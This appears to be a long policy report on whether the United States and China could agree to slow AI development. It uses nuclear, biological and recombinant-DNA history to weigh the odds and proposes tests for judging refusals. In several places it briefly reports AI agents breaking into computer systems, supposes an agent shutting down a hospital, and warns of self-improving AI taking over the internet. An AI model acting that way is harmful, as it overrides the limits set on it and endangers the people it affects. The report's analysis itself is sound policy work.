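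| US-China limit on capabilities or computing power | Slow or stop AI development | Neither government has publicly proposed one |

#### The dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to begin official talks on AI. China's commerce ministry says the first session took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the next round would be in November.

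The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Trump said Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due on 24 November, while 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the meeting took place or was cancelled.

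Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, similarly expected the governments to discuss what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and how to report either. Neither agenda included a limit on capabilities.

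Unofficial talks have done some of the preparation for an agreement. More than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai in November 2025 to discuss levels of AI risk and what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). An incident channel or a treaty would need shared definitions to work.

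#### The incident channel

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers and shuts them down. The company would first have to notice and tell the US government. Officials would then decide whether the incident was serious enough to report to their Chinese counterparts, who would have to believe them.

The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they alert each other. Either step can fail, and a warning that took four months, as Google's disclosure of its models' break-ins did, would come too late to help in a crisis.

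The governments have not said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). 玉渊谭天 wants deadlines for reporting and consequences for a government that fails to report.

A working channel for governments to report AI incidents to each other could prevent an accident from turning into a war, which would be very valuable even if AI development never slowed. It could also produce a shared record of what goes wrong, and a government that reported honestly would earn some trust. But each side could report every incident promptly and still train more dangerous models as fast as possible.

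In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, as a step between reporting and limiting. Each country could enforce these requirements on its own companies, and the other could check the published results without inspecting a data centre. But like Anthropic's pause on launches, the requirements would not restrain developers' internal use of their systems.

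### The British proposal

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction. Britain will lead the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts should check their work. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

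None of these sets a maximum capability or a waiting period. A strict version of the first could still slow development, because a developer would have to stop whenever it couldn't show it was in control. Much depends on the standards that Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish before this December's G20 summit in Miami.

Burnham himself said that waiting until November 2027 would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If Amodei's September warning about a botnet proves right, AI agents could take over the internet before the summit.

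Burnham is making experts from Britain's AI Security Institute available to other countries, and the institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Neutral technical experts could help two rivals that don't trust each other's tests, though China may not regard a close American ally as neutral.

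Other countries can also influence the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could make chip registration or location checks a condition of sale, but they would be unlikely to do so against Washington's wishes.

### Trump's refusal

Trump is the most immediate obstacle to an agreement on limits. At the UN in September he said he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence and called concerns about it a "hoax". A few days later he signed the voluntary White House Accord, which set no limit on the pace of AI development. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

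Trump wants the United States to keep its lead, but he has also called AI "almost completely good", with only some bad elements to watch. Someone who thinks that would see little point in slowing down even if China agreed to do the same. Proof that China would keep its word would address only his worry about losing the lead. To agree to a slowdown, he would also have to become more worried about the technology itself.

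Trump has already changed his position on talks. Within seven months, his administration accepted an official dialogue, an incident channel and an understanding on military AI, while continuing to reject limits. Xi and Trump expect to meet again in December, in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could use that meeting to publish rules for the incident channel, which would not require either country to slow down.

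## Did rivals in earlier races reach agreements?

The American and Soviet governments rejected each other's plans for controlling nuclear weapons in 1946. By 1972 they had stopped testing bombs above ground and agreed to limit their missile defences. A government that refuses limits, as Trump's does on AI today, may therefore accept some later. But the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and secretly broke it for about two decades.

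### The Manhattan Project without a German rival

American and British scientists began building an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. Germany's programme never got far, and by 1942 the German army had given up hope of having a bomb in time for the war. The Allies got firm evidence of this only in November 1944, when an American intelligence team found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

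Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, already had doubts. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut to a bomb, according to the biographical *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned that they had given up, he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

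Rotblat later asked why others had stayed, since many had also joined because of Germany. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, while others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He believed most scientists on the project had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

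Security officers had compiled a false dossier accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to take atomic secrets to the Soviets. Their chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving the Manhattan Project, so he had no chance to persuade his colleagues. They heard only that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

An agreement with Nazi Germany was never a realistic option, but some scientists proposed one with the Soviet Union. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviets about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. That September, Roosevelt and Churchill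 signed a memorandum that rejected Bohr's idea and called for steps to stop him leaking information.

Two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned the same month that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing basic science and creating an international inspection body. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, close to their forecast. Groves had thought Soviet industry was far too backward to catch up so soon.

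Telling the Soviets about the Manhattan Project would have given away less than Roosevelt thought, because their spies were already inside it. It is much less certain that telling them would have led to an agreement, since Stalin could have listened and still continued his own bomb program.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American intelligence agencies soon predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready by mid-1960 or mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Politicians compared these forecasts with American plans and warned of a "missile gap".

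The agencies later lowered their forecasts, but not nearly enough. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, republish an internal CIA study that sets the forecast of February 1960 beside the number of launchers the Soviets actually had:

| Middle of | Actual number | Most agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| 1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
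| 1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

For mid-1961, the agencies' forecast was 35 to 50 times too high.

#### How the analysts got it wrong

The analysts knew a lot about Soviet missile tests but almost nothing about how many missiles the Soviets had deployed. In spring 1960, a working group examined about 95 places that might hold launchers. Apart from the known test range, it found four possible sites and no confirmed operational missiles. One CIA analyst calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, who would have been hard to hide.

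This did not settle the matter, because American spy planes had not photographed much of the country. According to the CIA's review, the estimators concluded that a lack of firm evidence did not mean there were no missiles. That was reasonable, but in place of evidence they relied on what they expected a determined enemy to do. British analysts, working from much the same intelligence, made more accurate estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles, so the American error came partly from assumptions.

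Self-interest probably contributed to American overestimates of Soviet missiles. In 1960 the Air Force, which would gain most from a missile race, predicted about 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy predicted about 50. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also encouraged the mistake by boasting in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing the missiles, and CIA analysts believed him.

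#### How they corrected it

Two new sources corrected the estimates. In August 1960 an American satellite took more usable photographs of the Soviet Union in one mission than all 24 spy plane flights had. The following spring a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). They now thought the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first, cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model. They predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

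The Air Force still insisted there were about 50. One of its reasons was that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy pointed to a large missile force, an inference that photographs could do little to disprove.

Part of the threat the agencies described was real. The September estimate put the number of launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most within range of Europe. But the United States was ahead in intercontinental missiles by 1961, and probably by 1959. After Sputnik it had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, partly to close a nonexistent missile gap.

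#### The attempt at openness

To avoid such mistakes, President Eisenhower had proposed at a 1955 summit that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviets rejected the idea as spying. During the missile gap controversy, he stopped American flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months. Bird and Bird attribute this partly to Soviet complaints and partly to pressure within his administration to seek arms control. The pause may have helped diplomacy, but it also delayed photographs that could have calmed the public.

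Countries can underestimate their rivals' progress as well as exaggerate it. The first Soviet atomic test came years earlier than most American officials expected. When a rival is secretive, either kind of error can last a long time.

### Nuclear control: failure in 1946

In March 1946 a committee of American officials and scientists proposed that an international authority own all the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear facility. The committee did not think inspections alone would be enough. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would be at a great disadvantage if the system collapsed.

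Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a tougher version at the United Nations in June. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The Soviets would have to reveal their nuclear resources at the start, while the Americans would keep their bombs until the end.

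Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace saw the problem with this order. He said the Soviets' only two bargaining advantages were that the Americans didn't know how much uranium the Soviets had or how far their science had progressed. Baruch wanted to learn both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the opposite sequence. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before it could be confident that nobody was building new ones.

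The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed because the Soviet Union was set to veto it in the Security Council.

#### Did either side want an agreement?

The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on atomic bombs throughout the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Americans had given up on international control and, like the Soviets, were negotiating for propaganda.

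The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in Stalin's papers from autumn 1946, in which his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, complained that the Americans were attacking the Soviet plan to ban atomic weapons for having no international controls. Molotov proposed adding inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Forty years later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either.

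American policymaking was also muddled. Baruch rewrote the committee's plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for it. He then fought hardest over the Security Council veto. His critics thought the veto was irrelevant because countries could respond to a serious violation however the Council voted.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet programme. The Soviets had reason to fear this, because some American generals and writers wanted to attack before the Soviets had a bomb. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the plan.

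### The partial test ban of 1963

In 1958, twelve years after the Baruch Plan failed, the United States and the Soviet Union tried something much smaller. Scientists from both sides met to work out how to detect nuclear tests. Eisenhower then offered a conditional commitment to stop testing for a year if the Soviets did the same. Neither country tested for almost three years, although they had not signed an agreement. The Soviets ended the pause in September 1961, and the Americans resumed testing two weeks later.

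Talks on a permanent ban had meanwhile stalled over inspections. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive dust that aircraft can collect far away, which is how the Americans discovered the first Soviet bomb in 1949. But a small underground test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and scientists could not always tell the two apart with the instruments of the time. So the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, which the Soviets considered spying. By early 1963 the Soviets were offering two or three visits a year and the Americans were asking for seven.

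The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over on-site inspections to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, so the treaty they signed in August 1963 allowed those tests. It banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which could be monitored without inspections on either side's territory.

Public fear helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach an agreement. People were alarmed about radioactive fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two countries close to nuclear war. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not, which gave Khrushchev some evidence of his intentions.

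The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, argues that the treaty helped both countries develop weapons by making underground tests routine. France and China refused to sign and tested weapons in the atmosphere for years afterward.

### The missile defence treaty of 1972

In the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were developing interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. American officials worried that each side would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles, which was cheaper than building more interceptors. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967. Kosygin rejected it, saying that defensive weapons were not the cause of the arms race.

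Five years later the Soviets signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended areas with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. Each side would check the other with its own "national technical means", mainly satellites. The Soviets had rejected aerial photography in 1955, but each side now promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide anything from them.

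The treaty also created a joint commission to settle disputes and let either side leave with six months' notice. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviets denied breaking the treaty until 1989 and then agreed to tear the radar down. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against other countries.

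### What changed after 1946

The later agreements required much less. Baruch's plan would have put each country's most secret industry under foreign control, whereas the test ban let both sides keep improving their bombs.

The two sides were also more equal by 1972. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so any timetable for giving it up favoured one side. By 1972 each could destroy the other even after being attacked, and a little cheating would not have changed that. Zaidi and Dafoe think equal strength in 1946 might have made a fair bargain easier to find.

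Verification no longer required countries to let their rivals onto their territory, because the treaties covered things that could be detected from outside, such as fallout and large radars. Each side could therefore respond to a violation without first persuading its rival to admit it.

Stalin had died in 1953, and his successors had lived through the Cuban crisis. All these conditions changed within the same 26 years, so we can't say how much each contributed to the agreements. The Krasnoyarsk radar is the clearest evidence that verification mattered, because satellites detected a violation that the Soviets were denying. But verification can't be the whole explanation, because the 1958 pause in nuclear testing began before spy satellites existed.

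### A treaty without inspections: biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, without waiting for other countries. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable, and unnecessary for a country with nuclear bombs. They also feared that keeping them would encourage poorer countries to acquire a cheap means of mass killing.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention when it opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that had no peaceful purpose. The Convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

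Soon afterwards the Soviet Union expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise while developing weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people.

Some people working on the Soviet programme believed the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has suggested that American intelligence may have deepened this mistrust. It used a double agent to feed the Soviets false reports of a secret American programme, perhaps hoping to make them waste money. If he is right, the deception encouraged the Soviets to violate the Convention. But the Soviet military also wanted the weapons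 for their own sake, so mistrust may have been partly an excuse.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviets blamed bad meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. A defector from Biopreparat described the Soviet biological weapons programme to British intelligence in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

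Inspections might not have solved the problem. A laboratory can make vaccines and weapons with much the same equipment, and it can destroy a batch of germs before inspectors arrive. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, saying it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

Nevertheless, the United States gave up a whole class of weapons, and Soviet cheating did not seriously harm it. It could take the risk because its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. A country that gave up its strongest weapon under such a treaty would be in much greater danger.

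### The biologists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria related to those in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment.

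In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique and had much to lose if a rival ignored the letter and published first.

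As far as anyone knows, no one broke the pause. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced it with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones required sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They also agreed that scientists should not yet do the most dangerous experiments.

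The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into official guidelines in 1976. It paid for much of the country's biological research and could withdraw grants from laboratories that broke the guidelines. It gradually relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

#### When money arrived

Only a few people saw the technique's commercial value in 1974. Two years later Boyer co-founded Genentech, and three teams were soon racing to make bacteria produce insulin.

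One of the teams racing to make insulin in bacteria soon broke the rules. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, put the rat insulin gene into bacteria using a piece of carrier DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They said they later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. A Harvard team obeyed the rules for human genes by taking its work to a high-security military laboratory in England, where the experiment failed. Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not cover, and won the race in 1978.

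The organisers of Asilomar also limited it to accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was setting up laboratories to apply the same methods to weapons.

### How the conditions compare

| Case | Main parties | Could others see a violation? | Commercial value at the time | Shared fear of disaster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The Allies and Germany, then the Soviet Union | Only through spies | Very low | Mainly among a few scientists | No agreement |
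| Missile gap | Two | Hardly, before satellites | High for arms contractors | Fear of the enemy more than of an accident | No agreement and an American build-up |
| Baruch Plan | Two decisive governments | Not without inspectors | Expected from nuclear power | Strong among scientists and the American public, weak in Stalin | Failed |
| Partial test ban | Three | Yes | Very low | Strong | Largely kept; tests moved underground |
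| Missile defence treaty | Two | Yes, for anything large | Low outside the arms industry | Fairly strong | Lasted 30 years |
| Biological weapons | Many, with two main rivals | Rarely | High for related medical research | Moderate | The Soviets cheated |
| Recombinant DNA | Dozens of laboratories | Partly, through publications and grants | Low, but rising fast | Strong at first | Kept, then relaxed |

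Two governments failed to agree in 1946, while dozens of laboratories reached an agreement in 1974, so having few parties did not guarantee success. The treaties that rivals largely kept all limited something others could see. The biologists managed without strong verification, perhaps because an accident could have harmed them personally and a scientist who cheated could hardly have published the result.

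None of these agreements required anyone to give up a large income. The insulin race came closest, and within three years of the pause, scientists were bending the rules or looking for ways around them.

### Which of these features does AI share?

Frontier AI has few enough developers for negotiation to be practical, as nuclear weapons did in 1963. Satellites can spot a large data centre as easily as a missile site, but the work inside is as hard to judge as the work of a biological laboratory. A treaty limiting the construction of data centres would therefore be about as easy to verify as the missile defence treaty, and one limiting research methods would be about as hard to verify as the Biological Weapons Convention.

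AI differs most from early nuclear technology in its commercial value. AI companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and businesses throughout the economy use their models. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead AI development. Two presidents could stop nuclear tests by ordering their own officials to end them. To slow AI, they would have to restrain companies whose investors and customers want faster progress.

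Extra nuclear weapons lose much of their value once a country can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being useful. Without such a point, two rivals have a harder time deciding that they both have enough.

Fear of an AI disaster is less widespread than fear of nuclear war was in 1963. People had seen photographs of Hiroshima, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still predictions. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 frightened many people in the industry, but they killed nobody, and Trump has dismissed such concerns as a hoax. A more serious accident could change opinions, but waiting for one would be risky, as the Cuban missile crisis showed.

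In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe described AI as more open and international than early nuclear technology. American developers have since become more secretive, which narrows the difference and makes mistaken estimates like the missile gap more likely.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted limits may be more achievable than giving one authority a monopoly on a dangerous technology. The nuclear cases support this, but they also show that rivals can shift their efforts to whatever a partial limit doesn't cover. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their nuclear tests underground after the partial test ban of 1963, and AI developers could respond to a limit on pretraining by putting more effort into later stages of training.

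Time may be an even larger problem. In the 17 years between the failure of the Baruch Plan and the test ban, the rivals went from fewer than 20 bombs to well over 10,000, and they were lucky to survive. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, governments may have much less time to move from a failed plan to a modest one.

### Why these cases do not give a success rate

The success rate depends on what we count. Of the three treaties described here, the rivals largely kept two. But the same history contains at least ten proposals for restraint:

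- Bohr's approach to the Soviets
- international control of atomic energy
- Eisenhower's aerial photography
- the testing pause of 1958
- a complete test ban
- the partial test ban
- the missile defence treaty
- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the biologists' pause
- the Asilomar rules

Four of these led to restraint that lasted for decades or for as long as the parties intended, and the testing pause held for almost three years. The success rate therefore falls from two in three to four in ten when we include ideas that never became treaties.

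Even ten cases are not a fair sample. Historians write more about famous treaties and dramatic failures than about weapons that two countries quietly chose not to build, or proposals that officials dropped before anyone wrote them down. Most of these cases also involve the same two rivals, so they are not independent tests of whether rivals can cooperate.

In 1978 the Biological Weapons Convention would have seemed a success, because hardly anyone outside the Soviet Union knew about Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons program. Other violations may still be undiscovered. We also know this history only because the Cuban missile crisis did not end in nuclear war, so the record makes the decisions look safer than they were.

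To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to choose their cases before looking at the results. They could list every major weapon or hazardous technology that at least two rivals were developing after 1900, then record whether anyone proposed limits, whether the rivals agreed and whether they complied. They would still have to decide how closely each technology resembled AI.

Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole period they study, 1943 to 1951, as a single observation because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how leaders formed beliefs and responded to information rather than relying on outcomes. By that standard, the missile gap is as informative as any treaty. Analysts who had found no operational missiles outside a test range still predicted that there would be up to 200 within about a year, and they changed their minds only when they had photographs.

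## How can a reasoned refusal be told from a failure to consider alternatives?

People who refuse to slow down AI can usually explain why, but an explanation doesn't show that they are right or that they considered the alternatives. In 1960, American analysts could explain why they expected a large Soviet missile force, and their forecasts were still far too high. People who refuse may have compared the alternatives and found them worse, or their explanation may be the reason they never compared them. If they can identify a flaw in a proposed agreement, which they couldn't do without looking at it, they might accept a better one.

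### What "infeasible" can mean

In *Political Feasibility* (2012), the philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguish two kinds of obstacle. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, permanently rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, such as a country's economy, institutions and culture, only make it less likely, and people can sometimes change them. The speed of light is a hard constraint, so a chip in Shenzhen can't respond to a server in Singapore fast enough to be mistaken for a local chip. Antitrust law, a rival's distrust and nearly everything else people cite against slowing AI are soft constraints.

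When the constraints are soft, feasibility is a matter of degree. On Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's account, an outcome is more feasible the more likely people are to achieve it if they try. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the United States will seriously try to negotiate a treaty limiting AI, and a 40 percent chance that it will succeed if it tries. A forecaster would put the chance of a treaty at 4 percent. An American president deciding whether to try should use the 40 percent, because that choice is the president's.

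In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), David Estlund considers a man who dumps his rubbish by the road and says he can't bring himself to stop. For Estlund, a person is able to do something if he would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. By that standard, the man is able to stop but doesn't want to.

When executives say they can't slow down, they usually mean that they would lose too much, and rarely that they are unable to in this sense. OpenAI, for example, was able to halt its reinforcement learning for 11 days in September. The loss may be a good reason not to slow down, but executives who give that reason have to say how much they would lose and compare it with the danger. It also matters whose unwillingness they cite. An American president making plans can treat China's unwillingness as an obstacle, but not his own.

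### When nobody can do it alone

AI companies have a better excuse than the man with the rubbish, because no single company can slow frontier AI development as a whole. In *Utopophobia* (2020), Estlund describes a patient who needs one doctor, Slice, to operate and another, Patch, to stitch the wound. Each doctor intends to play golf whatever the other does. Slice can truthfully say that operating without Patch would be worse than doing nothing, and Patch can say that without Slice there would be nothing to stitch. The patient dies, although together they could have saved him.

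Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each be right that slowing down alone would achieve little, even if the three could achieve a great deal by slowing down together. So we can fairly expect each company to find out what the others would do before it gives up on slowing down.

### Sour grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls this an adaptive preference, a desire that a person unknowingly lowers to match what seems attainable. It differs from learning, in which someone tries a thing and dislikes it, and from deliberately training oneself to want less. If the option becomes available again, someone who had only adapted may start to want it, while someone who had learned probably won't.

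An AI executive might want a worldwide slowdown at first but conclude that China would never join. A few years later, he might sincerely feel that a slowdown would have been a mistake anyway. We could ask whether he would want one if China agreed, but his answer may reflect a preference he has adapted to what seemed possible. We would learn more from his reaction to a real Chinese offer.

Elster also discusses wishful thinking, in which people's desires shape their beliefs about the facts. This is more of a danger for those who favour a slowdown. Someone who badly wants a treaty may persuade himself that verification will be easy.

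### Six tests for a refusal

These ideas suggest six questions to ask about anyone who refuses to slow down. The answers don't add up to a score, because one serious gap in the reasoning can matter more than five good answers.

#### Did they answer the strongest proposal?

Refuting a weak proposal does not refute better ones. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticised a position he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi quotes his definition, which says that companies, their employees and countries must stop regardless of what others do, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

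In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replied that there is a better version of a unilateral pause. A company would stop its capability research, define the pause to suit its own teams, move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and start training again if nobody followed. The objection that a careful company would hand the lead to a careless one has much less force against a pause that can end.

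Advocates can abuse this test by calling a new version of their proposal the strongest whenever someone answers the old one. The proposal that is best in theory may also be hard to carry out. Irving himself doubts that companies would accept a conditional pause more readily than a plain one, because they would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do.

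#### Did they name the obstacle?

If a developer names the obstacle to cooperating, other people can check whether it is real. For example, a ChinaTalk article examined the claim that "China would overtake us" and concluded that limiting American developers' compute, or their use of AI to automate research, would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the step before, so giving up a large share of compute may cause only a short delay. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute, or four doublings, is worth about 13 months. If that is right, an American company that gave up half its compute would lose only about three months. This calculation is rough, but someone who refuses to cooperate and gives only "China" as the reason has not made even a rough estimate of the delay.

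The obstacle a critic names may still not be the one that decides the matter. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi lists common complaints about a proposal for an internationally negotiated slowdown. Some critics say America would never agree to it, some say China wouldn't, and others say the market can handle alignment without it. Anyone who trusts the market to handle alignment would still object if both governments agreed.

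#### Did they count the risks of racing?

A board can compare every risk of a delay, from lost customers to a rival's broken promise, with a future in which the company races and nothing goes wrong. It can also count only the harm to its own company, as the companies in Gan's model do.

The length of a discussion of the risks is a poor guide to whether a refusal is reasoned. Someone who has studied the dangers for years and thinks they are tiny may dismiss them in a sentence, while someone who mentions both sets of risks may weigh them badly. Nobody can measure the risk well enough to prove either person wrong.

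#### Did anyone ask the other parties?

Ahead of a protest in March 2026, the group StopTheRace.ai wanted AI companies to promise to stop their research if every other AI company in the world did so too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something like this in principle, so the protesters left his company off their route. Anthropic had expressed interest but did not commit to it in its new safety policy. After that, nobody could say that all rivals would refuse even to consider a joint pause.

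But Hassabis risked little by agreeing, because a condition that covers every company in the world will almost never be met. A "no" can be just as misleading if it is an opening position in a negotiation. Some leaders may also have asked their rivals in private, and outsiders would then wrongly conclude that they hadn't.

#### Did they help create the obstacle?

People who say that their rivals are racing may be part of the reason those rivals race. Alexander supports a global pause but also wants to keep a fallback, which he calls Plan C. Under this plan, careful companies build the largest lead they can, pause together when AI is about to become truly dangerous, and use the pause to work on making it safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up.

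Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He thinks people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone acted that way. Plan C requires companies to accelerate because they consider themselves the good ones, but any other company or country can reason the same way. If they all did, each would see its rivals speeding up and feel it had been right to accelerate.

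But an obstacle is just as real when the people it blocks created it. So the test is more useful for identifying who could remove an obstacle than for showing that a refusal is wrong.

#### Did they say what would change the answer?

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed set on racing "come what may", he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Because he states this condition, people who disagree with him know what evidence they would need to bring.

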